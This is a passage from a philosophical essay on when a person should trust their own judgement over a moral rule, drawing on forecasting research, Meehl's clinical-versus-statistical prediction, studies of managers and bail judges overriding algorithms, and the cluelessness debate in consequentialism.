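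The answer depends heavily on the variances. If the true values of breaches have a variance of 4 instead of 1, he should move halfway, and an estimate of 10 gives an expected gain of 3.5. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) likewise recommends pulling noisy estimates towards zero, but with care over how far.

An estimate of 10 should also make him wonder whether he has the right figures. If breaches average −3 and their estimates have a variance of 5, an estimate of 10 is almost six standard deviations above the average, which should practically never happen. He may have made a gross error, or this may not be an ordinary case, and he can't work out which from the formula.

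### Which cases belong together

The reliability condition depends on the share of cases that are exceptions, and that share depends on which cases a person counts together. In the example of the woman with 1,000 promises and equal stakes, suppose that a stranger needs help in 100 of the cases and 15 of these are exceptions, while the other 900 cases contain only 5. If she spots 80 per cent of exceptions and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate in both groups, the ratio of the two rates is 8. She needs a ratio above 5.7 in the first group, so she should trust her judgement there, but she needs one above 179 in the second, so she should keep every promise in that group.

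By dividing the cases this way, she gains 3.5 units over the 100 cases and loses nothing over the other 900, whereas she would lose 82 units by following her judgement in all 1,000. A rule with an exception for strangers in need therefore works better for her than either "always keep promises" or "use your judgement". This is one reason ordinary moral rules have familiar exceptions.

But she has to decide which group a case belongs to. Kaisla (2001), in *Rationality and Rule Following*, draws on Friedrich Hayek's theory of mind to argue that even a rule-follower must first interpret the situation to see which rule applies. One event can also belong to several classes. A woman who wants to skip an afternoon of carrying boxes may decide that a neighbour with a mild headache is a person in need. If she often does this, she adds ordinary cases to the first group and lowers the share of exceptions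 in it, perhaps so far that she should stop trusting her judgement there too.

Narrower groups of cases also provide less experience to draw on. Few people know how promise-keeping turns out when a stranger's car has broken down, five people are already carrying boxes and the friend is easily offended. If someone includes every detail, the case is unique, and there are no past cases to show how often exceptions arise. Kaisla quotes the economist Vanberg's view that a rule is worth adopting if following it brings greater overall benefits than adjusting case by case. Vanberg applied this test to types of situation, so anyone using it must also choose how broad those types should be.

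A person's reliability can also vary between groups of cases. Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, cites psychological findings that the same way of reasoning can work well in one environment and badly in another. Araki reports Heiner's similar point that people become good at handling information they meet repeatedly and get less reliable as they move away from familiar cases. Exceptions to useful rules are often unfamiliar, so someone who judges everyday promises well may do worse when a real exception comes up.

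### Errors that grow with the stakes

Every mistake in the worked example also does the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that an unjustified breach loses 1 unit in 900 of the ordinary cases and 10 units in the other 80, and that a justified breach gains 20. The woman again breaks 16 promises rightly, for a gain of 320 units, and 98 wrongly.

If her mistakes are spread evenly across the cases, 90 of them do 1 unit of harm each and 8 do 10 units each, for a total of 170, and she should act on her judgement. But perhaps temptation tends to be greater when more harm is at stake, as when someone thinks of breaking a promise to repay a big loan. If her overall false-alarm rate is still 10 per cent but she makes 40 of her mistakes in the 80 serious cases and 58 in the rest, they do 458 units of harm, and she should keep the rule.

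The condition still works if *l* is the average loss from the false alarms she actually raises and *g* is the average gain from the exceptions she actually spots. Averages over all cases can mislead her. Higher stakes may also make people more careful, which would make their serious mistakes rarer than their minor ones. To apply the condition, she therefore needs to know how often she is wrong and whether she is wrong more often when the stakes are highest.

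## What studies show about forecasting and overriding rules

Researchers have tested how well experts predict political and social events, and how well managers and judges do when they overrule a statistical formula. But nobody seems to have counted how often people are wrong when they think they have a good reason to break a promise.

### Experts and political events

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins describes the method in a summary with the same title. For each question, the experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

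*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, gives 82,361, perhaps because the reviewer counted the three possible outcomes of each question separately. The experts were overconfident. According to the review, about 15 per cent of the events they gave little or no chance happened.

Errors of this size matter when the possible harm is serious. Suppose a man expects that breaking a promise will do a little good, with almost no chance of a harm ten times as large. Breaking it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 9 per cent. If his "almost no chance" is as unreliable as the experts' was, the harm will follow 15 per cent of the time, and he should keep the promise.

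The experts in Tetlock's book forecast worse than both simple algorithms and more complex models, but other people did even worse than the experts. For that reason, Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, thinks the common summary of the book, that experts are terrible forecasters, is only partly true.

Later tournaments gave more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five teams and a control group estimate the probabilities of hundreds of possible events, such as a deadly incident in the South China Sea. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions concerned events a month to a year ahead, and that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 per cent. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran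 with Barbara Mellers. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said the results suggested that it is possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent. These forecasters showed skill on questions that had a definite answer, mostly within a year, so their success is little evidence that anyone can foresee more distant effects.

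Researchers can also predict, to some extent, which published social science findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) reports that in four forecasting projects, researchers' predictions were right 66 per cent of the time on average in surveys and 73 per cent in prediction markets, where they bet on the results. Laypeople who read a short description of each study were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the statistical evidence was.

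Someone who is right 66 per cent of the time does better than guessing, but she would need to be far more accurate to pick out rare exceptions to a rule. If she is equally accurate about exceptions and ordinary cases, her reliability ratio is 66 divided by 34, or about 1.9. When one case in fifty is an exception and the stakes are equal, she needs a ratio of 49.

### Social scientists against simple formulas

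The Forecasting Collaborative, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran two tournaments to test how well social scientists predict changes in society (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). It gave teams 39 months of American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party and several kinds of prejudice. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted monthly values for their chosen measures over the next year. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, used newer data to predict the remaining six months.

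The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple methods. One method predicted that a measure would stay near its historical average, another continued a straight-line trend, and the third, a random walk, started from the latest value and added random changes like those in the past.

In the first tournament, the social scientists did significantly better than all three methods on only one of the twelve measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. They did better than the public on four of the twelve. In the second tournament, they beat all three methods on five measures, but predicted polarisation less accurately than the straight-line method.

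The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to predict. Many teams forecast values close to the latest figures they had seen, just before several of the measures changed sharply. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary years, though the simple methods used no advance information about the pandemic either.

The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who plans to break a rule only when he feels sure. Teams forecast more accurately if they used simpler statistical models, had taken part in forecasting tournaments before, or included someone who had published on the subject, but most of these effects were small. Teams that revised their earlier forecasts in the second tournament did no better than teams that had just joined.

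A person choosing between two acts, however, only needs to predict how their results will differ, not the state of society. She may have no idea what will happen to life satisfaction next year and still know that calling an ambulance will help an injured cyclist. The forecasting studies are therefore better evidence about someone who breaks a rule to achieve a distant political result than about someone who breaks it to help a person in front of her.

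### Formulas against professional judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared professionals' judgement with statistical formulas. He focused on questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, and wanted both to have the same information. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 relevant studies. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

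*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever had a job. He scored each man by counting the facts in his favour. He then compared this method's predictions for 1,000 men with those of two prison psychiatrists. When Burgess's method predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess made a prediction for every man.

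Two later reviews that Recht summarises gave similar results. A review published in 2000 covered 136 comparisons. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of them, professionals in less than 6 per cent, and the rest were close. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the figures were 52 per cent for formulas and 10 per cent for professionals. The philosophers Bishop and Trout call the general finding "the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. One of their examples is a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did.

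Recht argues that formulas beat human forecasters almost by definition. A forecaster who uses only the recorded facts must make the same prediction for everyone with the same facts. If his score is an average over many cases, his best prediction depends only on how common the outcome is among those people.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the man reoffends and 0 if he doesn't), so a lower score is better. A table that gives every man a 20 per cent chance of reoffending scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A psychiatrist instead picks out 20 men and predicts with certainty that they will reoffend and the other 80 won't. If he does no better than chance, he is right about 4 of the 20, makes 32 mistakes in all and scores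 0.32. To beat the table, he has to be right about at least 13 of the 20.

Recht's argument applies only to the best possible formula. Burgess's simple sum was surely not the best possible, so it could have predicted less accurately than the psychiatrists. The success of such crude formulas is therefore an empirical finding and doesn't follow from definition alone. The argument also depends on the forecaster knowing nothing that the formula leaves out.

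### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that people sometimes know things that a statistical table leaves out. In his best-known example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay at home.

Suppose a table gives a 90 per cent chance that Glotz will go out tonight. If he has just broken his leg, that is a good reason to override the table. Finding a cyclist bleeding at the roadside is a similar reason to break a promise, because it is rare, easy to recognise and nearly decisive. Most reasons for departing from a rule are weaker. A friend might predict that Glotz will stay at home because he looked tired on Thursday. To improve on the table, she has to be right more than half the time when she predicts this. If his tiredness is unrelated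 to whether he goes out, she will be right only 10 per cent of the time.

Meehl therefore wanted to check how often people are right when they say that a case is different. If a psychologist felt surer than usual about a patient, Meehl proposed looking up how well he had predicted at other times when he felt that way. If he had done worse than the actuarial table, Meehl advised ignoring him, and concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word". Similarly, whether the woman who suspects an exception should break her promise depends on how often she is right when she suspects one.

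Most of the studies Meehl collected compare a formula with a person who judges every case without it, so they don't show whether people can recognise the exceptional cases in which they should override the formula. To test that, researchers have to give people the formula's answer and see what happens when they reject it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online questionnaire to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because they paid for several weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

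The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. The researchers then looked at about 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a higher rating. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

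Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with hires staying 6 to 7 per cent less time in the job. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who overruled it more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. But the result was similar when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12 per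 cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is uncertain.

The managers might also have been looking for something other than how long a worker would stay, such as how fast they worked. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

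The study doesn't show that managers should never make exceptions, because it compares managers who made many with managers who made few, and those few exceptions may have been good ones. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs. They cite research in which expert reviewers saw merits in scientific proposals that didn't show up in the applicants' CVs.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

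Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, came closer to measuring whether individuals gain by departing from a rule. They studied judges in a large American city who decide whether to release people awaiting trial. The law requires these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

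A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she predicts it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a policy of releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the court's rota. It assigned cases to judges almost at random, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and the outcomes of their cases helped the researchers estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

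About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the risk score. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The paper's averages show how a trained judge can do worse than chance. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. This implies that only about 9 per cent of the people they detained would have missed court or been arrested, so on average they detained safer people than they released. The 14.7 per cent is uncertain by a point or two, so the detained group may have been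 as risky as the released one, but even then the judges would have achieved little by choosing whom to detain.

Less skilled judges reacted to information of little predictive value. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not fall. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic facts such as race than more skilled judges did.

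The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the risk score, and they seem to have found some good reasons to depart from it. In the survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, none of which the score included. They overruled the recommendation about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A high rate of exceptions was therefore a bad sign among hiring managers but not among bail judges.

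Luck doesn't explain all of the difference. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half. Years of experience made no clear difference. Having been a police officer was the only background characteristic tested that clearly mattered, and former officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges.

The best policy for a court might therefore be to let skilled judges depart from the risk score and have the others follow it. The same could be true of moral rules. But skilled people are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge, and they could still estimate the share of skilled judges much better than they could tell which judges were skilled.

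Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite a 2022 study that found doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

Pressure to follow the recommendations may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

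### From risk scores to moral rules

Bail judges have a single legal aim, and court records show whether they achieved it with each defendant they released. A person who breaks a promise affects her friend's plans, a stranger's career, other people's trust in her and her own habits, and nobody records all of these effects. If researchers measured only some of them, they might count a good exception to a rule as a mistake. Recht makes a similar point about doctors and judges, who often consider benefits that the statistics leave out. But having many aims also makes results harder to predict and gives a person who wants to break a rule more ways to justify doing so.

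Recht also objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. This objection has less force for a consequentialist choosing a decision procedure, because she wants the best results across all cases.

The rules in these studies also differ from moral ones. Statisticians build a risk score from thousands of recorded outcomes, and the city in the bail study had updated its score several times. Nobody has tested the rule against breaking promises in this way, so the success of risk scores doesn't show that this rule works equally well. The rule is also much cruder than a risk score, because it gives the same answer in almost every case. Recht notes that even good formulas become less accurate as the population changes, and the conditions that made some moral rules useful may no longer hold.

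In other ways, the studies probably make departing from a rule look better than it is in moral life. Unlike someone who breaks a promise, a judge who overrules a risk score doesn't let down anyone who was counting on her to follow it. She also usually has nothing to gain from releasing one defendant and not another, so Moore's worry about wishful thinking applies less to her than to a man who doesn't want to spend his afternoon carrying boxes.

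The people in these studies also get better feedback than someone deciding whether to break a promise. A forecaster finds out within a year whether the event happened, and a judge can find out whether a defendant she released came back to court. Someone who breaks a promise to help a stranger get a job may never learn whether the stranger got it, and he can't observe what would have happened if he had kept his word. If he breaks four such promises a year for forty years, he will have 160 cases to learn from, about a quarter as many as the average judge in the bail study had.

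## Whether rules can be chosen by someone who cannot predict

Consequentialists recommend a rule because following it has good results, so somebody has to know what those results are. Critics object that people who know too little to judge acts by their results must also know too little to judge rules that way. For example, a man who has broken 160 promises in forty years, and never learned the results of breaking most of them, can hardly say when a promise should be broken. He seems no better placed to say that people should generally keep their promises.

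The objection looks even stronger for a rule that a whole society follows. Comparing a society where people keep promises with one where they don't requires predicting how millions of people would behave, which is much harder than predicting whether a stranger's car will start. Using the reliability condition doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it requires estimating how common exceptions are and how much harm a mistake does.

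### What a rule's record can show

The main reply is that a rule covers many similar cases, and people can learn how a kind of act usually turns out more easily than they can predict a single act. Suppose keeping a promise is better than breaking it by 1 unit on average, but the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10. If the differences are normally distributed, keeping the promise is better in only 54 per cent of cases, so someone who knows nothing special about their own promise can do little better than guess whether keeping it is better. If they could see the difference in 400 past cases, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of correctly finding that keeping promises does more good on average. More cases would make them surer of the average but would not help them predict how their next promise will turn out.

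In practice, nobody sees the results of both keeping and breaking the same promise. People have to compare the promises they keep with the ones they break, and they mostly break promises when something unusual has happened. In the bail study, the court's rota gave different judges similar defendants, but no similar process determines which promises people break.

A person can rely on a record that other people collected. In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl builds on Mill's appeal to people's long experience. A community may have settled on good rules over many generations even if none of its members can now explain why they are good. Someone who follows those rules is like a cook who always boils kidney beans hard without knowing what is poisonous in them.

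But a rule can also last for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. People who queue at a counter see within minutes whether queueing works, but a rule about who inherits land takes decades to show its effects, and the people who could change it may be the ones who profit from it. Slavery lasted for centuries in many societies, which shows that slave-owners wanted it and could enforce it, but not that it did more good than harm. Moore's presumption in favour of existing customs, even bad ones, doesn't help anyone tell useful rules from rules like these. *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* (Perl, 2019) adds that a belief isn't justified just because it is true. Even if a community has the best rules, its members can rely on them only if it arrived at them in a reliable way.

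A rule's record is also weak evidence of how well the rule will work in new conditions. People have long kept the secrets of friends and neighbours, but they have much less experience of keeping a secret about an infection that could spread around the world in a week. This weakens the case for the rule but does little to strengthen the case for individual judgement, since, as Heiner argued, people also judge less reliably in unfamiliar situations.

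Researchers can sometimes gather better evidence about rules than about single acts, at least for effects that appear within a few decades. Perl imagines a development economist studying whether people should be allowed to injure a stranger's toe to save someone's life. One rule would allow it only with the stranger's consent, and another would allow it without. Under the stricter rule, people might take more risks because their bodies were safe from interference, or fewer because they couldn't count on being rescued. The economist could look for societies with different expectations and compare them, but she couldn't study a single rescue this way.

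### Effects that nobody can follow

Consequentialists count all the effects of an act, however distant. In section 93 of *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore pointed out that a choice may affect the universe forever, but people who think they are choosing rationally look ahead a few centuries at most, and usually only years, months or days. They have to assume that later effects will not generally reverse the balance of good they foresee. Moore thought that without some reason to believe this, nobody could call any act even probably right.

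Moore suggested, though he admitted he hadn't proved it, that events depend more and more over time on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the person did. The effects of the act spread out and shrink to "trifling modifications", and in most cases it will be "all the same a hundred years hence". His argument for never breaking a useful rule needs this assumption too, because a rule that has the best results over ten years might have the worst over a thousand. Ignorance of the distant future therefore gave him no reason to prefer rules to individual judgement.

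Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that effects do not fade in this way. Suppose someone stops on her way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each place at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. They have a different child, who lives a different life and in turn affects which children other people have. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

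The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Greaves uses the theory of random walks, which says that the typical size of the sum of *n* independent gains and losses grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. Suppose helping the old woman does 1 unit of good immediately and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. On average, the later effects add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 units. Helping has only a 50.4 per cent chance of having better results overall.

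These random effects matter less when one assesses a general practice. If people help in this way 100,000 times, and the later effects of each act are independent of the others, the immediate good adds up to 100,000 units, while the later effects typically add up to about 25,000 units, good or bad. The practice then has about a 99.9 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. This is a reason to assess practices and not only single acts, but it doesn't favour firm rules, because people who considered each case separately and chose the immediate benefit every time would do equally well.

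Keynes replied to Moore that people can call an act probably right without knowing its distant effects. His reply relies on the principle of indifference, which is to treat possibilities as equally probable when there is no more reason to expect one than another. In chapter 26 of *A Treatise on Probability*, he argued that if nobody can distinguish the distant results of two acts, those results favour neither, so the act that does more good in the near future is probably right. In the example, helping has an expected value of 1 unit, even though it is almost as likely to turn out worse as better.

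This reasoning works only if a gain in one part of the future makes a better future overall more likely. A gain this year might not do so if the value of the future were like the beauty of a painting, where brightening one patch can spoil the whole. Keynes thought that people could allow for this in some cases, such as the value of a single person's life, and still draw probable conclusions.

Keynes's argument applies equally to acts and rules. It removes one reason to distrust individual judgement, because a person can compare two acts without knowing their distant effects. But Keynes also asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should prefer to act on the one that rests on more evidence. He found the question perplexing and did not settle it. If people should prefer the one with more evidence, a rule with a long record would have an advantage over a hunch with the same expected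 value.

### Lenman's objection

The philosopher James Lenman renewed the attack in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument. Many of the most important acts affect which people will later exist, so their foreseeable effects are a tiny fraction of their actual effects. If actual results decide what is right, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

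A consequentialist who judges acts by expected results can easily say that Hitler acted wrongly. Lenman replies that the only reason to decide by expected results would be that doing so leads to better actual results, and nobody can know that it does. This is the most general form of the objection to choosing rules. Bales wanted to evaluate ways of deciding by how well they turn out, which nobody can do if Lenman is right.

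MIT OpenCourseWare suggests solving this problem by treating expected results as what makes an act right, not merely as a guide to actual results. People would then only need to show that, on their current evidence, they should expect promise-keeping to do more good than the alternatives, even if they can't show that it will turn out best over all time. Consequentialists who accept this answer must give up the view that actual results make an act right.

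Lenman also attacks the principle of indifference. Greaves illustrates the standard difficulty with a shelf of books, each with a cover of one colour. The principle gives the next book a probability of one half of being red if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks some narrower version must be right. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does, so it would be arbitrary to think either more likely.

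Lenman also argues that saving a life gives a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act, because the benefit is tiny compared with the act's unknown effects. Chappell (2023) replies in *The Cluelessness Objection* that the value of saving a life does not depend on how much else is at stake. This seems right, since a paramedic has no less reason to treat a patient when a war breaks out elsewhere.

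### Random effects and systematic ones

Greaves calls ignorance about random effects, like those of helping the old woman, "simple cluelessness". "Complex cluelessness" arises when someone has reasons to think one option will tend to have better distant effects, different reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its effectiveness counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevented. Saving these children also changes the size of the population, because they may have children themselves and their parents may have fewer children when more survive. Some people argue that a larger population would be harmful and others that it would be good, and the effect could be bigger than the benefit to the children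 saved. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical.

Repeating an act many times doesn't show whether its total effect is good either. Suppose each net does 1 unit of good directly, and its expected effect through changes in population is anywhere from −5 to +5, depending on which arguments one accepts. The total is then between −4 and +6 for one net, and between −400,000 and +600,000 for 100,000 nets. As the number of cases rises, random effects grow more slowly than the direct benefit, but systematic effects grow just as fast. A rule may even be harder to assess than an act. Emily Clough, whom Greaves cites, worries that governments may provide fewer health services when outsiders pay for them. One small donation is unlikely to have that effect, but a rule that all rich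 people followed might.

Greaves considers giving such a person a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Buying nets then has the higher expected value on some of them and the lower on others. One could hold that both choices are permissible, that neither is, or that there is no definite answer. If both are permissible, the person has a modest reason to pick one policy and keep to it, because someone who pays for nets one year and campaigns for a smaller population the next may achieve nothing. Greaves thinks the view that there is no definite answer best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. But she is unsure how seriously to take the discomfort, because choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, and most people manage it calmly.

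Complex cluelessness is probably a minor problem for the man at the roadside, who has no particular reason to think that stopping for one motorist will systematically improve or damage the distant future. Cluelessness is a more serious problem for rules about foreign aid or family size, which are meant to change how whole populations live.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. At the least, whether a case looks simple or complex depends on what a person knows. Someone who has never thought about population might regard the distant effects of bednets as random, but no longer think so after an evening's reading.

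### Leaving out what nobody can assess

A simpler response to both kinds of cluelessness is to ignore effects that nobody can assess. Chappell argues that unknown effects count neither for nor against an act, so a known benefit should decide the matter until somebody shows how to revise the estimate. This doesn't require assuming that good and bad effects are equally likely. Chappell thinks more investigation may be worthwhile for a foundation spending billions than for someone giving a few hundred dollars.

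However, an effect that is unknown on its own may be closely linked to a known one. The man at the roadside counts it as a benefit if the stranger gets the job, but leaves out the other applicants because he knows nothing about them. If she gets the job, one of them doesn't, and that person may lose about as much as she gains. The gain and loss would then roughly cancel, leaving only the harm to the friend who waited for nothing, so breaking his promise would be worse than it looks to him. Someone who wants to break a rule can easily overlook effects in this way, so leaving out unknown effects may lead people to break rules too often.

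People also leave out effects they have never thought of. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Nobody published the idea that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. In 1930 people could not have given this outcome even a low probability, because no one had thought of it.

Greaves's method of matching each story with its opposite cannot be applied directly to a possibility that nobody has imagined. One could still assume that unimagined effects are equally likely to favour either option. This is reasonable when both options are familiar, such as keeping or breaking an ordinary promise. When one option is an old practice and the other is new, the new one will probably have more effects that nobody imagined. This favours the old practice only if such effects are usually bad, and some, such as the discovery of penicillin, have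 been good.

### Whether intuitions can support rule consequentialism

Ignorance could also undermine the usual argument for rule consequentialism. Hooker mainly argues that it fits people's moral convictions better than its rivals do. Derek Parfit, who defended a similar view, relied on convictions about particular cases. In one, you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and you can save the child's life only by crushing a stranger's toe without his consent. Parfit believed that crushing the toe would be justified.

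If rule consequentialism is true, whether you may crush the toe depends on what would happen if people generally accepted a rule allowing it. Perl argues that most people have no idea what would happen, so their conviction about the case cannot be evidence for the theory. He compares their conviction to an opinion about tax policy that someone holds only because of his social class. The opinion may be correct, but he doesn't hold it because of the facts that would make it correct.

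Perl supports this with an analogy. If Anne knows that a glass contains water and then learns that water is H₂O, she can conclude that the glass contains H₂O. Similarly, if people knew that crushing the toe was permissible and then learned that rule consequentialism was true, they should be able to conclude that rules allowing it have the best results. But people cannot find out how a rule would affect a society just from their feelings about crushing a toe, and an economist studying the question would have no reason to ask about those feelings. Perl infers that people who don't know these effects cannot use such convictions to support the theory.

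This argument is less of a problem for act consequentialists, because they usually start from abstract principles about goodness and doing as much good as possible. They can treat ordinary moral convictions as products of a useful decision procedure rather than as evidence for their theory.

A rule consequentialist can reply, following Mill, that people's convictions reflect what their community has learned, even if they can't explain it. But then the convictions are reliable only in conditions like those the community has experienced. Perl accepts this and applies it to a case adapted from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which a gremlin causes a new disaster whenever someone refuses to accept the morality of Roman slave-owners. Almost everyone is sure that beating slaves would still be wrong. Perl argues that on Mill's strategy this certainty would be like the illusion that a pencil in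 a glass of water is bent, which persists even when one knows the pencil is straight. Many people will find it easier to reject rule consequentialism than to believe that their certainty is like this illusion.

Hooker concedes that the actual results of a rule's general acceptance are "effectively impossible" to find out, and relies on reasonable expectations instead. An act consequentialist deciding whether to adopt a firm rule against breaking promises only has to ask what would change if she kept her own promises more strictly, given how other people already behave. She may already know part of the answer if her friends have stopped asking her for help because she broke earlier promises.

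## Deciding in advance when not to trust one's own judgement

A woman who adopts a firm rule against breaking promises will eventually find what looks like a good reason to break one. Several philosophers have advised preparing for this in two stages. In a calm moment, she estimates how often she is wrong when she thinks she has found an exception, and she adopts the rule if she is wrong too often to meet the reliability condition. Later, when she thinks she has found an exception, she treats the thought as a probable mistake and keeps her promise.

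In the example of the thousand promises, 14 per cent of the cases she suspected were exceptions, compared with 2 per cent of all cases. Her suspicion is therefore some evidence of an exception, and she should ignore it only because it is too weak to act on when the stakes are equal.

Someone can consistently trust her judgement in a calm moment and expect to apply the principle of utility badly later, when she will be short of time or her own interests will be at stake. Jeremy Bentham made fun of the idea that consulting the principle could be bad for utility. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, accepts the idea about future occasions but thinks it is confused if it concerns a decision someone is making now, because if she can apply the principle successfully, she should, and if she can't, she doesn't know that ignoring it would be better. Elstein is too strict about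 the present, since a woman who has drunk a bottle of wine can know that she is calculating badly now. But he is right that it is easier to predict bad judgement than to notice it at the time.

Elstein adds that someone who predicts consequences badly has to care about keeping promises and feel guilty when she breaks them, because intending to follow the rule isn't enough. If she still cares only about results, her earlier intention will give her no reason to keep a promise when breaking it looks better.

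### Hare's archangel and prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare set out the best-known version of this procedure in his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people apply simple principles learned growing up, such as not telling lies. At the critical level, they consider the details of a situation and work out what would be best for everyone affected, as an act utilitarian would. Critical thinking decides which principles people should learn, and what to do when two of them conflict. As an example of such a conflict, Hare imagined that he had promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend from Australia turned up, who was in Oxford for one afternoon and hoped to see the colleges.

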